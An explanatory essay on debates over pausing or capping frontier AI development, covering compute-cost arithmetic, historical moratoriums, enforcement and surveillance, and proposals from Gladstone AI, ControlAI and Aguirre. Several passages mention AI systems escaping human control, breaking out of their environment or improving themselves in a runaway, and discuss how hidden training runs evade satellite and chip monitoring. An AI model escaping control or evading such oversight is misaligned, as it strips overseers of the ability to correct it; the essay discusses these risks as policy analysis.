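Better algorithms shorten the time. Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. That is 1.33 halvings a year. Hardware adds between 0.33 and 0.5, so together they undo the price rise in about two years:

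3.5 ÷ 1.33 + 0.33 to 0.5 halvings a year ≈ 1.9 to 2.1 years

Later estimates make the time shorter. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a yearly improvement of about 1.3 times for hardware, much the same as Barnett's, and about three times for algorithms. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithms. If *h* and *a* are the yearly factors for hardware and algorithms, the time to undo an elevenfold rise is

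years = ln 11 ÷ ln(*h* × *a*)

| Assumed progress | Yearly fall in training cost | Time to undo the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's hardware rate alone | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 7 to 10 years |
| Barnett's hardware and algorithm rates | 3.2 to 3.6 times | about 2 years |
| Hardware 1.3, algorithms 3 | 3.9 times | 21 months |
| Hardware 1.3, algorithms 60 | 78 times | 7 months |

The highest estimates in the range are somewhat suspect. Researchers estimate these rates by looking for models that match an older model's ability with less compute, and a few models released close together can distort the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless calculation of this kind could show an improvement of 5¹² times a year, by assuming that a fivefold gain in one month will be repeated every month for a year.

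Undoing the price rise would only return frontier training to its cost before the ban, which was already very high, so Barnett also asked how low the cost could go. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to about 10²⁴ operations over the billion seconds a person has lived by age 30. From Carlsmith's estimate, Barnett inferred that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which then cost around $1 million. But by Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took some twenty times as many operations, and GPT-4 did not reach human level. The brain may be evidence that a cheaper method exists, but we can't infer from it when anyone will find one.

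One of the chips that trained ImageGPT can give a rough idea of when a single machine might be enough. At 30% of its peak speed, it performs about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations in a year, and training GPT-4 took about 18,000 times that. If the number of operations needed fell threefold every year from 2023, then by about 2032 that one chip could train a model as good as GPT-4 in a year. A dangerous model would presumably need more operations than GPT-4 did, so it would come later, but this timescale is still within the pause that Barnett was worried about.

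### Would a pause slow the algorithms?

These calculations all assume that progress continues at the same pace during a pause. One reader of Barnett's essay objected that a ban which made hardware ten times more expensive would discourage companies from improving it, since profits pay for the improvements. Barnett thought algorithmic progress would be harder to slow because small experiments and published papers sustain it. He wrote that stopping these would take an unprecedented system of global monitoring and a police force that suppressed what we ordinarily consider free speech.

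The best evidence for his view comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) by Peter Barnett, a different researcher with the same surname. He lists 36 improvements in training methods used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Half of them could still have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used for GPT-2, or under a limit of eight H100 chips, Nvidia's standard AI processor at the time. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving.

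But half of the improvements may not account for half of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of the measured gains came from developers' growing compute budgets rather than a steady supply of new ideas. If so, a cap that stopped budgets from growing would also slow the measured gains, and someone secretly training a model on a few chips would benefit less from recent methods than the yearly averages imply. Peter Barnett also counted improvements that people found while companies were paying them well to look. AI Impacts expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically in a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries.

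The longer a pause lasts, the more it would have to slow progress in hardware and algorithms. If a pause made costs take twice as long to halve, the 21 months in the table would become three and a half years. An elevenfold price rise would last ten years only if hardware and algorithms together improved by no more than 27% a year, and fifty years only if they improved by no more than about 5% a year. A cap on training compute might hold improvement to 27% if investors also lost interest. Holding it to 5% would probably require governments to restrict chip development and research as well, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that monitoring research faces serious political and practical obstacles.

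### The precedents

Barnett pointed out that some moratoriums on technology end quickly and others turn into indefinite bans. His examples of short ones included the biologists' halt to some recombinant DNA work in 1974 and the American pause of 2014 on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. His lasting examples included the bans on testing nuclear weapons above ground and on human cloning. Manheim added the ban on CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer.

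The two short halts were easy to enforce because the people who called for them controlled the work. In 1974, a small community of scientists stopped its own experiments. In 2014, the US government withheld funding from certain studies of influenza, SARS and MERS, and resumed it in 2017 under a new review process. Neither halt was designed to stop companies that spend their own money, as those training frontier models do.

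A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect, so nobody could secretly break the 1963 test ban treaty. A large training run uses a lot of electricity but leaves no fallout, and a small one is much harder to notice. The treaty's members also gave up little, because they could go on testing underground. Even so, the voluntary halt that began in 1958 broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. France and China never joined the treaty and tested above ground for years afterwards.

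A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes instead. The treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, and violations could be detected by measuring the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. AI chips also have few makers, but a company that gave up advanced AI would have no substitute with the same expected profits.

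Governments and companies have little to gain from human cloning, and the ban on it can survive an occasional violation. When a scientist in China altered the genes of human embryos, which many countries also forbid, the authorities arrested him, and the resulting children threatened nobody. In an email quoted in *Pause For Thought*, Barnett argued that a ban on AI could have no exceptions, because banning it in the United States achieves nothing if someone can train it in Switzerland. Germany's ban on nuclear power, by contrast, works well even though France runs reactors next door.

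American nuclear power is the best evidence against this argument. AI Impacts imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. It acknowledges that the dates are not quite fair, since one half-built plant was finished in 2016. That person might have expected the cause to be a war, an economic collapse or a police state, but it was regulation that made new plants uneconomical. Countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970, so rules in one country seem to have slowed the technology everywhere.

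AI Impacts explains this by saying that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a cluster, it does not usually reappear abroad. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, but AI Impacts counts only the United States and France as having developed them independently. If this holds for AI, a pause would work best before anyone has built the dangerous system, and the work seems less likely to move abroad than Belrose fears. But AI Impacts concedes that AI is easier than most technologies to research remotely and to copy.

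Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that banned them and then secretly continued its programme. The equipment is small and has legitimate uses, and AI hardware would be similar if dangerous training ever became cheap. Most of the successes that AI Impacts describes have lasted only about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about whether a ban could last for centuries.

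### Would enforcement lead to a police state?

Barnett illustrated what enforcement might eventually look like by quoting philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones constantly send recordings to officials, who can intervene when they see something suspicious. Barnett warned that such a regime could create distrust that outlasts it, just as decades of communist rule still affect how eastern Germans vote.

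Hardware estimates from 2026 help show when such methods might become necessary. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly because of its cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and at 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. If a dangerous training run needed 100,000 chips today and that number fell to a third each year, it would reach 10,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over six.

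Even after six years, inspectors could track each new AI chip from the factory and monitor the sites that hold them, rather than watch everyone. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would still work when dangerous runs need few chips. The main problem would be hidden chips already in circulation, along with consumer graphics cards, which their analysis leaves out. *The Closing Window* concludes that control through computing hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough for a dangerous run. A government determined to keep the ban would not need to look into ordinary homes until about that point.

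Alexander thought the police-state worry was "silly". In his view, treaties fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them, as happened with the Kyoto agreement on climate change. People who dislike AI may support a ban, he wrote, but not once it interferes with their laptops or gaming computers. He used an online forecasting tool to test how far he could delay advanced AI by severely restricting everyone's computing power. The latest date he could get was 2070, compared with 2040 without the restrictions.

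Alexander was less sure that a long ban would need a police state. He pointed out that California has nearly banned new housing, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a police state. Barnett replied that the US Supreme Court had upheld zoning in 1926, and that people at the time had feared an intrusive expansion of government, which did follow. Alexander still gave some weight to the possibility that ordinary regulation would slow progress in hardware and algorithms so much that AI never reached laptops.

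*Deconfusing Pauses*, a later post on the same forum, separates a permanent worldwide moratorium from measures that merely slow AI down. Safety rules, liability and high costs might delay AI by years or decades without a world government or the threat of force. One reader agreed that a moratorium of years or decades could be very good, but thought a permanent one would have to stop scientific progress in general or put all people and computers under constant surveillance. The author replied that the moratorium could last as long as enforcement improved faster than the means of building superintelligence. Enforcement might improve that fast, but AI systems would probably do some of the enforcing, and better AI makes surveillance easier for governments that want it for other reasons.

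### Can a pause both fail and last too long?

Belrose and Barnett made nearly opposite predictions. Belrose thought most treaties like this fail, and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny. She recommended reading her essay together with Barnett's, because a reader who rejected one argument against a pause could still accept the other.

It is consistent to argue that a global pause would probably collapse and that it might lead to tyranny if it held. But the probabilities of these two outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. Someone who is 90% sure that a pause would collapse can give only a 10% chance to one that holds, and that 10% has to include the pauses that end well. The stronger the evidence that a pause would fail, the less the danger of tyranny can count against it. One commenter told Barnett that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause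 before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so he would not call a totalitarian outcome extremely unlikely.

The harm from a failed treaty depends on when it fails. A treaty that nobody signs wastes only the diplomats' time. Alexander suggested that governments negotiate one and sign it only if enough others do, so that none gives up an advantage alone. If a treaty collapsed after fifteen years, the harm could be much greater, because the collapse would release a large compute overhang in countries that no longer trust one another. Belrose makes a strong case that this later failure would be harmful, but she needed to show that it was likely. A commenter on her essay, apparently Manheim, complained that she had assumed without argument that arms control for AI was impossible.

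Both authors also needed to show that a pause was unlikely to end at the point when researchers had learned enough to continue safely. Barnett thought this because nobody could prove a system safe. Yet he didn't think such proof was necessary, since he expected companies to train AI systems to be kinder than most people. When a commenter pressed him, he put the chance of human extinction within a century at about 65% if no AI systems cared about humans, and at about 25% if some did or if they all cared a little. He accepted that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state and said he might choose the police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. He opposed an indefinite pause largely because he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was weak, and he preferred compulsory liability insurance and licences for powerful systems.

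AI Impacts did not share Alexander's fear that the world would probably suffer catastrophe or steep decline within a century if a pause lasted. It cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the next century, and it expected other technologies to keep making the world richer.

### Mechanize and the claim that AI is inevitable

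In 2025, Barnett founded Mechanize with Erdil and Besiroglu, whose estimate of algorithmic progress he had used in his essay. The company aims to automate all work. That October, its founders published *The future of AI is already written*, an essay arguing that people have little control over which technologies they develop. They cited inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, and isolated civilisations that developed along similar lines. They argued that machines that can fully replace workers would be so valuable that someone will build them, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

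Simultaneous invention is good evidence that stopping one inventor won't stop an invention, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that binds all the inventors at once, as the ban on CFCs did. The founders' claim is also about whether AI will replace workers, while most pause proposals are about when. In 2023, Barnett himself thought there was up to a 50% chance that the law would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. That would be enough time for much of the safety research that pause advocates wanted, even if the same machines were eventually built.

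## 2024 and early 2025: compute caps and the dispute over how much evidence they need

The 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 but did not say how to measure a model's power. Over the next two years, three proposals turned the pause into a legal limit on compute that inspectors could check. Harris, Harris and Beall wrote *Defense in Depth* (2024) for the US State Department. The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025.

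| Proposal | Ceiling | Duration | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense in Depth* | A level of training compute that an agency chooses | Until the agency moves it | A new US agency, later an international one |
| *A Narrow Path* | No superintelligence, with licences for large or very able models | At least 20 years | National regulators under a treaty |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, 10²⁰ FLOP per second to run it | Until countries agree to lift it | The US government, then an international agency |

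All three would ban some models before anyone had built them or shown that they were dangerous. LeCun had said that only real harm found in a trial would justify stopping a product. By 2024, other critics were making a more careful version of that objection.

### Gladstone AI's ceiling

The State Department paid $250,000 for its report from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI. Harris and colleagues spoke to more than 200 people over 13 months. They feared that someone would steal an advanced model and use it as a weapon, or that its developers would lose control of it.

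They wanted the executive branch to impose interim safeguards for one to three years. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to license AI development. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, companies would need the agency's permission to train models above one level of compute, and training above a higher level would be illegal. The agency could raise the ceiling once developers gave enough proof that the most advanced models were safe, or lower it if someone found dangerous abilities in existing models.

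To choose the levels, Harris and colleagues used what they called a breakout timeline, which is the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. Their example aimed for 18 months to match GPT-4. One of the chips that trained ImageGPT performs about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a year, so the number of chips that would take 18 months to train GPT-4 is

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.2 × 10²¹ × 1.5) ≈ 12,000

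Anyone with fewer chips would need longer, so the government would have at least 18 months to notice and respond. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and a regulator who assumes the worst case would therefore have to set a lower limit.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report*, thought the structure was sensible but the numbers were far too low. In the example he describes, the ban began at 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used for GPT-4. He considered 10²⁷ the lowest realistic ceiling and 10²⁸ more likely. He expected that adopting the example as written would seriously harm American competitiveness and push development abroad, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than China. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, replied that the numbers only illustrated the method, since any specific figure would soon be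 outdated.

TIME had described the example ceiling as just above GPT-4's level, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 was well over it. A twofold difference in compute hardly matters when researchers compare models, but under this law it would determine whether a company had committed a crime. A regulator would need developers to report their compute, because outside estimates aren't precise enough.

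A State Department official told CNN that the report did not represent the government's views (Egan, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*). A White House spokesperson pointed to President Biden's executive order and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training runs above a threshold. The government used compute thresholds to decide who had to report to it, and Allen didn't expect that to change without "some kind of exogenous shock". In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), the data scientist David Bader said there was "a lot of hype" but also many real threats.

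Many specialists also preferred to use thresholds as triggers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends treating a threshold as a means rather than an end in itself, and having a way to update it. If a regulator sets a threshold too low, a harmless developer has to fill in forms when the threshold triggers reporting, but has to stop training when it triggers a ban.

Mowshowitz already shared most of Gladstone's fears, but he didn't think its report would persuade an informed sceptic. Gladstone acknowledged that it had to rely on theory to judge the risk of losing control of AI, because there was no direct evidence either way. It quoted worried laboratory employees, but Mowshowitz pointed out that a sceptic could assume these were the three most worried people out of 200. Gladstone had also asked laboratory experts for the chance that an AI incident would have "global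 and irreversible effects" during 2024. Egan reports that the answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and that Gladstone warned they were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, which was the most likely outcome even at the 20% estimate.

### Twenty years without superintelligence

ControlAI proposed a much longer term. It wanted countries to immediately adopt measures that would stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, and then build international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. Researchers would use the time to develop a science of intelligence and learn to build powerful AI that people could control.

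ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had already proposed a global cap on training compute in *Taking control* (2023). The group's new plan also restricted what AI systems could do. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists four conditions: no AI may improve other AIs, break out of its environment, operate without known bounds or reach superhuman ability at general tasks. In a policy brief, the group proposed national regulators that would license developers of models above certain levels of compute or general intelligence.

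A 20-year plan needs conditions like these because better algorithms would erode a fixed compute cap long before the 20 years were up, a problem Matthew Barnett had raised in 2023. But the conditions would be hard to apply. A regulator can count operations, but would have to decide what counts as one AI improving another, and programmers were already using language models to write code. Starship006 called the conditions "fairly costly" and expected the measures needed to meet them to be unpopular. A LessWrong reader objected that *A Narrow Path* treated superintelligence as inevitable, while the sources it cited described it only as possible. The criticism was fair, because many people would accept a 20-year ban only if they thought superintelligence might otherwise arrive within that time.

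### Aguirre's two caps

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre proposed capping training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP, about 48 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. He wrote that this was more than anyone had used to train a model so far. The cap would not have stopped anyone at first, but training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and training Grok-3 had already taken more than twenty times as much as GPT-4. At that pace, the largest developers would have reached the cap in about seven months.

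Aguirre's other cap limited an AI system's running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which he roughly equated to the output of about 100,000 H100 chips. Models can solve harder problems if they do more computation while answering, and a cap on training alone would not limit that computation. He thought limiting speed would help prevent a runaway in which an AI system rapidly improves itself.

Aguirre also tried to close a loophole. A company can train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with little extra computation. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, he therefore counts the large model's training towards the small model's total, but excludes trial models discarded along the way.

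The American president would first ask companies, on national security grounds, to halt any new run above the cap. The request would cover any company based in the United States, doing business there or using American-made chips. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and large clusters of AI chips would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. If other countries refused to take similar steps, the United States could lift its pause, which partly answers the lead objection.

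Aguirre was candid about the weaknesses. A compute cap would cover more and more ordinary hardware as chips improved, and people would object to the surveillance. Better algorithms might also make it necessary to lower the cap, or make compute almost irrelevant. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, close to the rate Matthew Barnett had used. To hold ability constant for four years at that rate, the agency would have to cut the cap by a factor of about 39:

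10²⁷ ÷ 2.5⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is only slightly more than GPT-4's training compute, so in four years his cap would have to fall roughly to the level that Mowshowitz called unreasonable in 2024. AI algorithms may improve more slowly than that, but any cap meant to last would need an agency with the power and political support to keep tightening it.

The federal government was instead loosening its rules on AI. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, so companies no longer had to report their largest training runs. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Aguirre called the bill "quite low-touch" and said most AI companies had opposed it, publicly or privately. In his veto message, Newsom said regulation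 should be based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued on their blog that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, but AI has never caused an extinction or anything close enough to serve as a comparison. Nobody has a theory of AI from which to calculate the chance either, as astronomers can use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact. The estimates therefore rest on people's judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%.

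A good record doesn't help much here, because most forecasting questions are about events that are neither very rare nor unprecedented. Suppose one forecaster gives a type of disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If 1% is right, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no disasters in 300 independent trials:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

It would therefore take about 300 such questions to reject the higher estimate with much confidence. Extinction gives forecasters no practice questions at all.

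This matters for a pause because its benefits may outweigh its harms if it cuts the risk by one in 100,000 but not if it cuts the risk by one in a million, and nobody knows how to measure that difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued on democratic grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They preferred policies that make sense whether the risk is large or tiny. They said a policy with serious downsides, such as limiting the release of open models, needs a better justification than a disputed probability.

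They were right that a number from a survey cannot justify a criminal ban. But an unreliable estimate may be too low as well as too high, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the size of the risk. Their argument is strongest against people who derive a specific cap from a probability estimate, and weaker against Gladstone AI, which chose its example ceiling by asking how much warning a government needs. A regulator would still have to decide how much economic harm that warning is worth.

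### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor set out an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They expected AI to change society as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. Laboratories can invent methods quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories adopt them slowly, especially when mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this delay would give people time to find and fix problems.

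They also distinguished a model's capability from its power. A model may be able to plan an attack, but it needs access to money, machines or other people's computers to carry one out. They wanted organisations to control that access and monitor how AI systems use it. They favoured defending against misuse at the point of attack. A request for a marketing email doesn't show whether someone will use the email for fraud, but email filters can still catch the fraudulent messages.

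They called this approach resilience, and it includes protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents, training government experts and helping defenders use AI. They opposed policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because many people would then depend on the same few models and a single flaw could harm them all. Such policies would also need almost perfect enforcement, since one leaked model could undo them.

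Like LeCun's rule, resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. It is much weaker against a new pathogen, which could spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine. Slow adoption also offers little protection from an accident inside a laboratory, because the developer can use its newest model from the start.

The two approaches are more compatible than they appear in the debate. A cap could give society more time to build its defences, and those defences would still be useful if someone evaded the cap. Narayanan and Kapoor objected mainly to the harm a cap could do. They thought that if AI turned out to be a normal technology, drastic restrictions would have needlessly delayed its benefits and concentrated power.

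### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at the Bletchley summit. It described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, AI may improve so suddenly that they are unprepared or can no longer prevent harm. The report made no policy recommendations, but it noted two ways to ease the dilemma: measures that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, and a requirement that developers show a model is safe before releasing it.

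The following month, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell attacked the demand for evidence more directly in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that the evidence available to governments is biased because AI companies decide what to disclose about their own models and fund much of the research. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that have happened before and are simple to measure. Governments that wait for this evidence will therefore tend to miss new and diffuse dangers, they argued. They compared calls for delay with those of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which had insisted for decades that the science was not settled.

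The comparison with tobacco companies supports disclosure better than it supports a ban. Those companies were hiding evidence that smoking kills people, and forcing them to publish it would have changed the debate. Forcing AI companies to publish everything they know might reveal a serious danger, or it might show that they don't know much either.

Casper and his co-authors drew the same practical conclusion. They proposed 15 measures for gathering evidence, including model registration, compute reporting, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. None of these measures caps training. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted many of the same things, so by early 2025 the two camps largely agreed that governments should be able to see what AI companies were doing, but still disagreed about whether governments should stop any of that work before examining it.

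### What happens while a government waits

If some measured ability doubles every *T* months, and a government takes *R* months to respond after seeing a problem, then in the meantime the ability grows by a factor of

2^(*R*/*T*)

In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published one such measure. It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long a task could be before leading AI models failed at it half of the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent models suggested a pace closer to four months. For three response times, the growth would be:

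| Time to respond | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times |
| 42 months | 64 times | about 1,450 times |

If the best model could do one-hour tasks when a danger appeared, its successors 18 months later could do tasks of about six hours, or 23 hours at the faster pace. The last row uses three and a half years, which by Aguirre's count is the time from the proposal of the EU's AI Act until it took effect. No trend is certain to continue that long, but the row shows how poorly ordinary lawmaking suits a technology that improves this quickly.

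Danger doesn't rise in proportion to ability, so a model that can do tasks six times as long isn't six times as likely to kill someone. METR counts a task as within reach when a model succeeds half of the time, which may be far too unreliable for an attack that requires many steps to go right. The task may also be harmless, the model may have no access to anything dangerous, and defenders can use better models too. But danger can also rise faster than ability. A model that can do every step of making a weapon except one may pose little risk until a small improvement lets it do the last step.

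The sum is more useful as a reason to prepare. A government that already has inspectors, reporting rules and legal powers may be able to respond in six months instead of 18. At the faster pace, ability would then grow less than threefold instead of 23-fold. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case, although it holds that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks. It warns that governments need a long time to build the capacity to govern AI and may run out of time if they wait for the uncertainty to clear.

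This preparation doesn't require a cap, but it would make one easier to impose later. Someone who thinks all AI regulation tends to expand might oppose it for that reason. Mowshowitz considered this one of the best arguments against regulation, along with the likelihood that governments would write the rules badly. He criticised Gladstone AI for leaving both out.

### What would change their minds?

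Supporters of the caps said evidence could change them, but required much more evidence to raise a cap than to lower one. The agency Gladstone AI proposed would need sufficient proof of safety to raise its cap, but could lower it if an existing model showed a dangerous ability. Aguirre suggested raising his cap if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. Nobody in 2025 could prove that a large neural network was safe, so his cap might have stayed in place indefinitely, as Matthew Barnett had predicted of pauses in general.

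Narayanan and Kapoor were less specific about what would make them accept a restriction. They wanted policymakers to tell researchers what evidence would be useful, and cited studies of marginal risk, which measure how much harm a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. In November 2025, they co-wrote an essay with several people who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly escapes human control. Both groups agreed that if a much stronger form of AGI arrived and spread in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. A cap meant to prevent such a system would be too late by then.

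In September 2024, Holden Karnofsky, then a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed if-then commitments as a way to settle such questions in advance. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to stop deploying or developing it until it was secured against theft and misuse. Such a commitment answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since it depends on a test result rather than a probability of extinction. But people would still have to agree on the test, and a company could decide not to run it.

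Politicians may not wait for the right test either. Allen expected American policy to change only after a shock. Aguirre, who unlike Allen wanted a halt, wrote that people would probably come to support one only because of an intense campaign or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster".

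## 2025: whether a pause would give China the lead

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that wrote out its reasoning before it answered and performed almost as well as the best American models. DeepSeek said training had cost about $6 million, though that figure covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

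The executives and officials who warned in 2023 that China would gain on the United States during a pause had given no figures for the gap. DeepSeek's R1 suggested that it was small. GPT-4 scores 126 and R1 scores 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. DeepSeek had used only about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, so a legal cap on compute at GPT-4's level would have permitted R1. Epoch AI's scores also place R1 between two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini from September 2024 and o1 from that December, so OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. R1 was good evidence of how quickly a Chinese company could follow an American one, but not of how quickly it would have progressed alone.

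### From Paris to the Action Plan

Three weeks after R1 came out, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He thought it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

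In the passage that The American Bazaar quotes, Vance said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to block them. He did not name China there. In another passage, in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, he said America led in AI and that the administration "plans to keep it that way". He also repeated a version of Andreessen's bootlegger argument, warning that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) includes his caveat that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window".

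The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations, including China, signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not. The statement didn't ask anyone to stop training models, so the American government refused to sign something much weaker than a pause.

That May, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked Vance whether the government could stop AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. This objection does not rule out a pause that China joins.

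On 23 July, the administration published its AI policy under the title *Winning the Race*. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the policy's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens with a statement from Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the White House's announcement (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable".

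The plan addressed safety by recommending research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of frontier models for national security risks. But it had no provision for stopping if the tests went badly, and its title suggested that any delay would be a defeat.

The government did not consistently protect the lead either. The Action Plan encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, including their Chinese competitors. In December 2025, Trump approved export licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip much better than those China could make in quantity. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said America was "literally handing away our advantage".

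Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defends the decision. It argues that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is close enough for a few years' delay to decide who gets it first, and that AI progress seemed to have stalled. Epoch's index kept rising at its earlier pace in 2026, so the second claim now looks wrong. The first is sound and also applies to a pause. A lead of several months is most valuable if decisive AI is near, but building AI nobody can control would also be most dangerous then.

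### How far ahead is the United States?

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said America was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and worked out how long ago the leading American model had roughly the same score.

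A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, a gap of 14 months. This gap helps settle a dispute from 2023, when Craig Martell said America would lose its leadership if it stopped for six months, and FLI said six months was too short for others to catch up. FLI was probably right, because even if Chinese developers had kept working at full pace during the pause, they would still have been about eight months behind when it ended.

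Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the tests. The Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, to evaluate Chinese models, according to its parent agency, NIST. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results showed the model matching models that were about two months old.

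CAISI used a method from educational testing, which estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

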